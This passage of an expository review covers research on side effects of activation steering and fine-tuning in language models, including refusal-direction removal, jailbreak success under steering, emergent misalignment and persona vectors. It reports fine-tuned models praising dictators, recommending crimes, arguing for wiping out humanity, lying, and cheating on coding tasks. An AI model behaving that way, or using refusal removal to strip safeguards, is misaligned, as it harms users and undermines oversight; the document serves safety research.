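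The map has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new steering vector, from the strongest decrease to the strongest increase. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for ordinary cosine. These forecasts are still rough, since repeating the measurements would be expected to give a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91. The map also works for behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector.

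The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour alone explains 34 to 49% of the variation in size, compared with 5 to 15% for the steered behaviour. Some behaviours apparently change easily whatever the researchers steer. A list of these sensitive behaviours identified the largest effects better than the propagation map did, but compiling it requires steering the model many times.

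### Side effects on safety tests

Siu and colleagues measured fewer qualities but used existing safety tests, many of which have correct answers. They grouped the 18 datasets into nine "perspectives": refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. Social behaviours include sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. Epistemic integrity covers common misconceptions and whether the model distorts an opinion when asked to rephrase it. Normative judgement covers simple moral questions and political views.

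The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to hallucinate less, to be less biased or to stop refusing harmful requests. They removed refusal instead of strengthening it because adding the refusal direction is known to make models refuse everything. If y is the score on a dataset before steering and y' is the score afterwards, their two measures are

effectiveness = average of (y' − y) / (1 − y) over the datasets for the steered perspective

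entanglement score = √(average of (y' − y)² over the datasets for the other perspectives)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, gives an effectiveness of 0.5. For refusal, the score is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, so higher effectiveness means a less cautious model. The entanglement score measures the typical size of the side effects, with extra weight on large ones. If one dataset out of four changes by 0.4 and the others stay the same, the score is 0.2, although the average change is 0.1.

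The table gives the entanglement scores in percentage points, averaged over the models and methods and leaving out political views:

| Measured | Refusal removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
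| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Some effects were much larger than the averages. The largest drop on a social behaviour was 76 points, and removing refusal lowered the score on moral questions by up to 26 points. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers 25 points to the right in one case and 28 points to the left in another.

Reasoning scores hardly changed, so a developer who tested only whether a steered model could still answer hard questions would miss most of the side effects. Scores on questions about long documents also changed little, by at most 6.1 points.

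The entanglement score counts harm and improvement alike, so Siu and colleagues also measured them separately. Harmful changes made up 52% of all changes but 84.3% of the total when each change is squared, so they tended to be larger. The main exception came when the researchers removed refusal, where most of the squared change in epistemic integrity was improvement. Perhaps a model that no longer avoids controversial material is also less likely to soften an opinion when rephrasing it. These models became less cautious without becoming less honest overall, at least on these two tests of honesty.

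### The same goal, different side effects

Side effects also depended on how the researchers computed and applied the steering vector. Of the five methods, DIM and ACE compute a difference in means and remove that direction from the activations. CAA, developed by Panickssery and colleagues, adds a difference-in-means direction instead. PCA and LAT add the direction along which the activations, or the differences between them, vary most.

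In the standard setting, only DIM and ACE removed much refusal. The averages in the table also include the three methods that hardly changed it, and therefore understate the side effects of successfully removing refusal. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to invent fewer facts also made it more faithful to a text in the prompt when the method was PCA, but less faithful when it was CAA. Whether reducing one kind of hallucination appears to reduce or increase the other can therefore depend on the method.

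The side effects also differed between models. Removing refusal greatly worsened explicit bias and moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly affected them in Qwen-2.5-7B. Reducing hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In another experiment, steering Llama towards better moral judgement with ACE or CAA made both kinds of bias worse.

Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may explain these differences, because unrelated features could overlap differently in each model, but they did not test this. Accidental overlap seems a poor explanation for Ong and colleagues' results, because random directions had almost no effect and most of the variance followed one recognisable pattern. Superposition could still account for some of the side effects outside that pattern.

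Some side effects are avoidable. In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected vectors that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering often worked better on refusal and hallucination, but the entanglement score frequently more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts whose activations resemble those of prompts that call for it. For refusal, this kept the gain in effectiveness and held side effects near the standard level. It worked poorly for bias because the method could not reliably tell bias prompts from ordinary ones. Conditional steering limits which prompts are affected, but it does not separate the traits on the prompts where the vector is applied.

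### Could the measurements be misleading?

As in comparisons between models, a judge that favours a certain style could make separate behaviours look linked. To test for this, Ong and colleagues had the same judge score unsteered replies. The strongest pattern in those scores explained only 8.6 to 10.0% of the variance, compared with 64% for the effects of steering. Pairs of behaviours defined as near-opposites were also no more common among the significant effects than among all pairs.

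Reply length could also have caused the dominant pattern, since a judge might give longer replies higher scores on many scales. But a model based on length alone explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects, and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted the scores for length. These checks would not rule out that the judge may have been responding to some other sign of elaboration that varies more in steered replies than in ordinary ones.

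A second judge from a different family of models ranked a subset of the replies in nearly the same way (correlation 0.93), but the two models could share a bias. Agreement with human judgement was weaker. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours, and the correlation with the judge's ratings reached the target of 0.70 for only four.

Siu and colleagues avoid the problem for many of their tests, including the moral questions, by checking multiple-choice answers mechanically. But the largest side effects they found are on social behaviours, which GPT-4o judged. Earlier work found that GPT-4o agreed only moderately with people on these tests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

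Strong steering could also push a model into states that never occur in normal use, and side effects found there might reveal little about how it normally works. Ong and colleagues therefore limited the steering strength for each behaviour, rejecting any that made the text repetitive or more than 20% less predictable to the unsteered model. Three directions in Gemma-3-4B later turned out to have exceeded their limits. Across the permitted range, most effects grew roughly in proportion to steering strength. This suggests that weaker steering has the same side effects on a smaller scale, and that they do not appear suddenly when steering becomes too strong for the network to filter out.

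Fluent text does not guarantee normal activations, however. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest permitted pushes were 30 to 80% as long as a typical activation vector, compared with at most 10% in the Gemma models. These percentages are hard to compare between models, but pushes as large as Qwen's could well take it outside its usual states. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors in combinations of up to four, and found that both the intended traits and the text's coherence deteriorated as the number of vectors grew.

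Neither study shows whether its results hold for much larger models, since the largest model tested has 12 billion parameters. Siu and colleagues also limited replies to 64 tokens, without any written reasoning. They tested Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and at all three sizes, removing refusal affected social behaviours more than other behaviours. Ong and colleagues found more significant side effects in Gemma-3-12B than in Gemma-3-4B, even though their measurements were about equally sensitive in both. So far, there is no sign that side effects fade as models grow within this range of sizes.

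## Do traits become independent when the overlap between their directions is removed?

When the directions of two traits overlap, they can be made perpendicular, as in the earlier example with honesty and caution. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this. It shows that when activations are weighted sums of feature directions, and those directions are almost perpendicular, changing one feature distorts the output only slightly. But a language model runs many more layers after the point of steering, so the effect on behaviour still has to be tested.

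### Five personality traits made perpendicular

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, ran such a test on the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used two open models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, and computed each trait's direction from dialogues labelled as high or low in that trait. They then steered the models towards and away from each trait as they answered interview questions from a personality inventory. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The effect of steering is the rating when the model is steered towards the trait minus the rating when it is steered away, so it can be at most 4 points.

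The researchers compared six versions of the directions. The cosine similarities are for Llama-3-8B:

| Version | Change to the directions | Largest remaining cosine |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | None | Above 0.5 |
| C1 | Shrink all overlaps together | About 0 |
| C2 | Take the traits in order and remove from each its overlap with earlier ones | About 0 |
| C3 | Remove only overlaps above 0.5 | 0.47 |
| C4 | Remove half of each overlap above 0.5 | 0.53 |
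| C5 | Make all five perpendicular at once | About 0 |

If the five directions are the rows of a matrix D, version C5 (full orthonormalisation) replaces them with

D' = (DDᵀ)^(−1/2) D

This spreads the change evenly. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6 are 53 degrees apart. Each turns by about 18 degrees and ends up with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to its original. The method in C2 would leave the first direction unchanged and turn the second until its cosine similarity to its original fell to 0.8.

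The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B before any change (C0) and after full orthonormalisation (C5):

| Steered trait | Own change, C0 | Largest side effect, C0 | Own change, C5 | Largest side effect, C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9 | Neuroticism −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9 | Agreeableness 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0 | Neuroticism −2.5 |
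| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7 | Neuroticism −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2 | Agreeableness −3.1 |

Steering openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness, and the side effect was still slightly larger after the directions had become perpendicular. All 20 side effects in Llama averaged 2.3 points with the partly overlapping directions of C4 and 2.2 points with the perpendicular ones of C5. Ministral-8B also had large side effects in every version. Its neuroticism direction hardly changed neuroticism, but in C5 it still lowered extraversion by 1.1 points.

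In version C2, two of Llama's directions worked backwards. Steering towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3.0 points, and steering towards extraversion also lowered extraversion. The software is a likelier cause than the one Bhandari and colleagues give, which is the order in which the method processes the traits. Subtracting an overlap cannot reverse a direction, but standard routines for this step often return a direction with its sign reversed.

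Making the directions perpendicular also seemed to make the text less fluent. For openness, the fluency rating fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when the model was steered towards the trait, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when it was steered away. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the traits share components that the model needs to write fluently. However, fluency fell about as much in C3 and C4, which kept much of the overlap. The figures for unmodified directions also come from an earlier paper by the same group, so some of the drop may reflect differences between the two experiments.

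### Is the coupling in the model, the labels or the judge?

Steering Llama towards openness or agreeableness raised every trait that people tend to find attractive and lowered neuroticism. This may reflect how the model represents personality, but it could also come from the labelled dialogues or from a judge that rates pleasant answers favourably on every scale.

The published averages give some reason to doubt the judge's ratings. Nearly all of them are multiples of a tenth when openness is steered, a ninth for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and an eighth for extraversion and neuroticism. These denominators match the number of questions about each trait in the standard 44-question Big Five Inventory. The judge therefore seems to have rated all five traits from only the eight to ten answers to questions about the steered trait. When openness was steered, for example, it would have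 had to infer how neurotic the model was from answers about art and new ideas, and may have relied on their general tone.

Psychologists call this kind of spillover between ratings a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 language models that scored essays on several qualities. After adjustment for real differences between essays, a judge's scores for separate qualities still had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. For one group of trained human raters, the correlation was between 0 and 0.07. A halo effect of this size could inflate the side effects in the personality study, but it probably could not produce all of them.

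*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) avoided a shared judge by training a separate classifier for each Big Five trait. It still found side effects in 13 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. As steering of one trait increased, the scores for other traits often rose or fell steadily. The average correlation was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma-3-12B. These correlations measure how consistently the other scores changed, but not by how much.

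The links between traits in the models also differed from those in people. In people, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues found the expected signs in only 46% of the cases they could check. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose and fell together in 10 of the 13 models, but the expected link between neuroticism and conscientiousness appeared in only one.

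The labels are another plausible source. Bhandari and colleagues took their dialogues from *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 100,000 dialogues based on how people express personality. If speakers with high openness also sound friendlier in these dialogues, the openness direction will include friendliness. Making it perpendicular to the agreeableness direction removes only the friendliness that the agreeableness direction captures.

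In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much smaller side effects with directions computed differently. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B to show or suppress each trait and used the activations from its own replies. They then held a push towards being outgoing constant and varied a second push from less to more compassionate. The agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. The side effect was about a seventh as large as the main effect, compared with two-thirds for the same pair of traits in Llama-3-8B after full orthonormalisation.

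Feng and colleagues did not force these directions to be perpendicular, and a language model was again the judge. So neither overlapping directions nor a language-model judge always produces large side effects. But this test covers one pair of traits, steered in one order, in a different model. Feng and colleagues also found that the "nervous" and "careless" directions were positively similar, which they attribute to descriptions of anxious people in the training text.

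The rubber-duck experiment is the clearest evidence that the model itself can be a source of the coupling. Hahm and colleagues planted a link, and it survived when they made the two directions perpendicular. For the Big Five, nobody has yet measured how much of the coupling comes from each source. Having people rate each trait separately, from answers to questions about that trait, would be a useful check.

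### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

For a small push, the layers after the steered one act roughly like a matrix J, much like the propagation map that Ong and colleagues fitted. If r_B is the direction along which we read trait B near the output, the effect of steering trait A on trait B is

r_B·(J v_A)

Suppose the steering vectors are perpendicular, with v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and the later readings use these same two directions. Let the later layers be

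J = [[1, 0.5], [−0.5, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Then J v_A = (1, −0.5), so steering A raises A by 1 and lowers B by 0.5. But J v_B = (0.5, 1), so steering B raises B by 1 and also raises A by 0.5. In the earlier example of opposite signs, the reading directions differed from the steering vectors. Here they are the same, and the later layers alone cause the side effects.

The calculation also shows how to remove the side effect. If we steer A with (1, 0.5) instead, the result near the output is (1.25, 0), and B does not change. This new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with v_B, and its component along v_B cancels the change in B that the later layers would otherwise cause. To leave B unchanged, the vector for A must therefore be perpendicular to Jᵀr_B, which is (−0.5, 1) in this example, rather than to v_B.

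In a real model, J differs for every prompt and describes only the effects of small pushes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that the J-lens uses such a matrix averaged over many prompts. A correction based on this average could work for most prompts but fail for some.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives direct evidence that later layers change the direction of a steering vector's effect. It compared vectors trained at different layers to improve a model's reasoning and found that they worked about equally well. But a few layers after the researchers added one of these vectors, its effect on the activations was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that later layer. So we should not expect two traits' directions to stay perpendicular through the network, and the perpendicular refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues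 tested did weaken each other's signal in later layers.

### Removing a side effect instead of an overlap

An engineer who cannot rely on angles can search for a vector that has the wanted effect and lacks a particular unwanted one. Li and Kasneci did this for the loss of safety that they had found when steering unrelated traits. Their method is called CAST, for "Constrained Ablation for Safe STeering". It starts from an ordinary steering vector v, learns a direction r of length one, and removes that direction from the vector:

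v* = v − (r·v)r

Training chooses r to solve a constrained problem:

minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε and L_refusal ≤ 0

L_safety measures how much less likely the steered model is to begin refusing a harmful request. L_effect measures how far the model's predictions move from those under the original vector, on prompts that bring out the steered trait. L_refusal measures any increase in refusals of harmless requests compared with the unsteered model. During training, the method gives a constraint more weight whenever the current r violates it.

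Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the share of attempts to get past the model's safeguards that succeeded, averaged over the three traits and seven kinds of attempt:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
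| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The geometric repair, removing the standard refusal direction from the vector, helped only a little. CAST nearly eliminated the damage, including for three kinds of attack not used in training. The new vectors kept 88 to 113% of the original effect on the steered trait, depending on the model. They increased refusals of harmless requests by at most about 4 percentage points compared with the original vectors.

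Li and Kasneci conclude that steering's harm to safety can be separated from its benefit. But in both Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the new vectors than with no steering. The vectors increased caution, which L_safety rewards, rather than leaving it unchanged.

The separation also depends on both constraints. For corrigibility in Llama, training without the limit on false refusals raised the false refusal rate 13 percentage points above that of the unsteered model, and training without either constraint raised it by 50 points. In a separate test of power-seeking in Qwen2.5-7B, removing a second direction cut the steering effect from 1.11 points to 0.49. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as tightly entangled with the useful ones.

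Wollschläger and colleagues reduced a side effect on truthfulness in a similar way. Removing the usual difference-in-means direction for refusal lowers a model's TruthfulQA score. In Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell from 70.8 to 63.3. The researchers trained a different refusal direction with a penalty for changing the model's replies to harmless prompts, and removing that direction lowered the score only to 67.9. Across seven models, the drop was on average 40% smaller than with the usual direction.

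Both methods protect only what is measured during training. Ong and colleagues found many side effects, and a developer would need a measure and suitable prompts for each one that mattered.

### Steering only some inputs

Conditional steering, which Siu and colleagues used to limit side effects, comes from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). The researchers computed a second vector c, which represents a condition such as "this request is harmful", and compared the activations with it:

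h' = h + αv if cos(h, c) > τ, and h' = h otherwise

Here τ is a threshold. This method shares the abbreviation CAST with Li and Kasneci's constrained method, but the two are unrelated. Among later versions, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the strength of the push to the input, and *GAPS* (2026) controls the push separately for each neuron at each step of the reply.

The benefit of conditional steering depends on how often the condition applies and how accurately it can be detected from the model's activations. Suppose 5% of prompts call for steering, and the detector catches 90% of them but also triggers on 2% of the others. The vector is then active on 4.5% + 1.9% = 6.4% of prompts, so about 94% of prompts have no side effects. Conditional steering therefore suits refusal, which few requests call for, but would help much less with honesty, which matters in almost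 every reply.

### Combining several traits

A developer may also want to change several traits at once. The simplest way is to add their vectors, but if the vectors overlap, each trait can change too little or too much. *ORBIT* (2026) compared directions for writing styles at one layer and found a cosine similarity of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If every vector has length one, adding a single vector moves its own style's reading by 1. Adding the first pair moves each style's reading by 0.55, and adding the second pair moves each by 1.46. When the lengths differ, the longer vector can dominate the sum.

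Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to correct for the overlap between trait directions in Llama 2 7B Chat. They described each activation by one coordinate per trait and set all the coordinates together, instead of adding a fixed vector for each trait. For pairs of traits with similar directions, such as power-seeking and coordination with other AIs, they measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the setting for the other. The standard deviation was 1.51 with ordinary addition and 0.83 with the new method.

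Most of the improvement came from setting values instead of adding pushes. When the researchers set the values one trait at a time, without correcting for the overlap, the figure was 0.98 for the trait they set first and 0.36 for the one they set second. The correction mainly made the order irrelevant.

The method also left some traits coupled. Ogasawara and colleagues wanted a model that was warm without being sycophantic, as a therapist should be. They measured how often it preferred the answer that showed each trait:

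| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Less sycophancy, more warmth (vectors added) | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Less sycophancy, more warmth (new method) | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Even with the new method, the model was less warm than before steering. Few of the examples used to compute the directions were warm without being sycophantic, so the link between the two traits may come partly from the data.

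The widest test of combinations is in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), which steered Qwen3-8B towards all 171 possible pairs of 19 general traits, from agreeable to evil. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong. In 67, one stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points compared with steering towards that trait alone. In the remaining 40, both fell by more than 20 points.

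All 40 of these failures involved two traits that the model shows only weakly without steering, such as evil and sarcastic, or angry and evil. Pairs that included a trait the model already shows strongly may have avoided this failure because such a trait needs little help from the vector. This finding rests on only three strong traits, because the other 16 were weak without steering.

The angle between the vectors was a poor predictor of how well the traits combined. Pairs in which one trait dominated were the closest to perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine similarity of −0.02. The mean was 0.13 for pairs in which both traits stayed strong and 0.24 for pairs in which both fell.

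Zeng and colleagues used the strongest setting for both vectors, so the combined vector was typically about one and a half times as long as either alone. Some pairs may have failed because the combined vector was too long, not because the traits conflict. Adding a random vector of the same length to each trait's own vector would have tested this, but the study did not include that control.

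## Why does training one behaviour change others?

Like steering, fine-tuning has side effects, some of them on behaviours that seem unrelated to the training data. Models trained to give bad answers in one field can become harmful in many others, and models trained to sound warm make more factual mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether such behaviours were linked before fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment

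In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for Python code with code containing security flaws. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised dictators, recommended crimes and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues measured misalignment by having a second model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed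 in advance.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the flawed code mostly did not either when the user asked for it as material for a security course. The flawed code was nearly identical with and without that request, so the broad change seems to depend on what the code implies about its author.

Training a model to write insecure code also led it to praise dictators, though the two behaviours seem unrelated. They were therefore not separable in the fourth sense, separability in training.

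Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. They fine-tuned eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets, including insecure code and wrong medical advice, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate is r before training and r' afterwards, their measure is

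Δ = (r' − r) / (1 − r)

which is the share of the possible increase that occurred. They also trained control models on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts. The table gives the averages:

| Behaviour | Trained on bad answers | Trained on good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.23 | 0.00 |
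| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The deception questions come from MASK, the honesty test described earlier. The models lied on 40 to 70% of them before training, which left little room for an increase and makes Δ look large. In Gemma-4-31B, for example, a Δ of 0.43 corresponds to a rise of only 12 percentage points.

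A single pattern, in which all eight behaviours rise together, explained 77.5% of the variance. This pattern describes differences between models, because Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average effect before the calculation. The models differed widely in how much they changed, from an average Δ of 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. If some models change more than others under the same training, one pattern will dominate whether or not the behaviours share a mechanism, so its dominance doesn't establish a single underlying trait.

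Other results from the same experiments show that the behaviours do not always change together. The researchers compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight original questions. In 68% of these pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20, most often deception. Different kinds of sycophancy also changed by different amounts. The models became more likely to match their answers to a user's politics, but hardly more likely to abandon a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?"

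The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least. Domingues and colleagues suspect that training had a limited effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it adjusted the attention layers in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Gemma-4-31B had an average Δ of only 0.079, but its deception score rose about as much as the average model's. It is therefore unclear whether emergent misalignment is becoming less of a problem in newer models.

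### Misaligned personas

A persona is a character that a model can take on, with traits that go together. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed that narrow training strengthens a bad persona, and the model then also shows that persona's other traits. They worked at OpenAI, so they could examine GPT-4o's activations.

They first showed that the effect does not depend on code. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset caused broad misalignment. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same fields had no such effect.

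To find the cause of the misalignment, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million learned features. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 features that had risen most, and steered the model with each one. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

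In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of many kinds of characters, including people who give terrible advice. When a developer fine-tunes the model on terrible advice, training can make those examples more likely by strengthening the model's tendency to write as such a character. People who give terrible advice in the pretraining text tend to have other bad traits too, so the model acquires those as well. Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in reasoning models. After they rewarded the models for incorrect answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or one called "AntiGPT".

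However, not all bad behaviour came from one persona. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its accuracy, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. In another experiment, models trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive. Training can therefore make a model more dishonest without producing the overt malice seen in the original experiment.

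Wang and colleagues also found that reversing the training affected the narrow and broad behaviours differently. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct answers. Training on 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, and training on 120 examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer training, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good health advice apparently suppressed the bad persona but left more of the coding habit in place than secure code did.

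*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35%, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. The harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to make a model drop its restrictions, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

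Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature raised its misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. This feature activates on prompts that ask for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Only about 20% of the features that looked relevant caused any misalignment. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never did, so the effect is not a general result of disturbing the model.

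Two results from the replication also complicate the persona explanation. The amount by which fine-tuning strengthened a feature did not predict how much misalignment that feature caused. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the feature that was most effective at causing misalignment could not reliably be used to remove it from models that had acquired it through training. A persona feature can therefore be enough to cause misalignment even if fine-tuning produced it in another way.

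### One subspace for four fields

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad training, using a contrast close to the trait of caution. The model first wrote a reply under a neutral prompt. It then read the reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as carefully cautious. The words of the reply were identical, so any difference in the activations had to come from who the model took the speaker to be.

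From many such differences Nadaf computed a subspace of four dimensions, within a residual stream of 5,120, for each of four fields: code, medicine, finance and sports. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length one that span two of these subspaces, their overlap is

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of UᵀV) / 4

The subspaces for different fields had an average overlap of 0.51, on a measure that is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random ones. The model therefore appears to represent a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in much the same way.

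Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from the activations. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

Removing Nadaf's subspace does not seem to have reduced misalignment simply by damaging the model's usual manner as an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that personas in several models differ mainly in how close they are to the default assistant. Nadaf's subspace partly overlapped with that axis, but removing only the part outside it still reduced misalignment to 0%.

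The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, whose share of replies fell from 0.902 to 0. If bad advice in one field and general misalignment had separate mechanisms, we might expect the model to learn the first without the second. Reckless advice in one field may instead be part of a generally reckless character.

This result has other possible explanations. The removal may have stopped the model from representing bad characters at all, which would block the narrow behaviour even if it were otherwise separable from the broad one. The judge's alignment score also determined both rates, so anything that made every answer more aligned would lower both. The experiment therefore shows that this method could not separate the two behaviours, but it does not rule out that another method could.

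The subspace also matters less once training has finished. Removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Either the misalignment also depended on something outside the subspace, or removal at that stage was a weaker intervention.

### Predicting a change of character from the training data

If fine-tuning changes traits by shifting the model's persona, a developer might be able to predict the change from the training data. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to do this that needs only the trait's name and description in addition to the data.

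To find a trait's persona vector, researchers first have a language model write pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI", and questions that could bring out the trait. *Identifying Persona Vectors Allows AI Model Builders to Edit Out Sycophancy, Hallucinations* reports that the model under study answered each of 40 questions ten times per prompt. A judge then scores how strongly each reply shows the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which follows a similar procedure, kept replies to the prompt that calls for the trait only if they scored above 50, and replies to the opposing prompt only if they scored below 50. Each reply is represented by a vector h̄, the model's residual stream at one layer averaged over all the words in the reply. The persona vector v is the difference between the mean h̄ of the two sets of replies. Zeng and colleagues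 computed vectors this way for 53 traits.

To predict the effect of a dataset, *Persona vectors* compares its replies with those the model would have written itself:

projection difference = average of (h̄ for the dataset's reply − h̄ for the model's own reply)·v / ‖v‖

The comparison matters because some prompts produce a high reading regardless of the reply. A user who asks for compliments will get a flattering answer from almost any model, so training a model on such an answer teaches it little. A dataset should change the model only where its replies differ from those the model would already give.

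In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this measure predicted fairly well which datasets would make the models more evil, more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts. It also worked on individual examples from real conversations. Training on the examples that scored highest for sycophancy made the models more sycophantic than training on random examples, even after a language model had filtered out the openly sycophantic replies. Some of the high-scoring examples were romantic role-play, which few people would have expected to teach sycophancy.

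The predictions suggest that fine-tuning moves traits along directions that already existed, but they don't explain why several traits move at once. For instance, training on wrong answers to maths problems increased all three traits. The researchers left open whether similarity between persona vectors predicts which traits appear together. Zeng and colleagues' results on combined steering suggest that similarity is a poor predictor.

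### Does a trait keep its direction when the persona changes?

A persona vector normally comes from the model's default assistant character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that the vector changes when a prompt gives the model a different persona. The direction for assertiveness, for example, depended on which persona was active. These changes were consistent across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and in what steering did.

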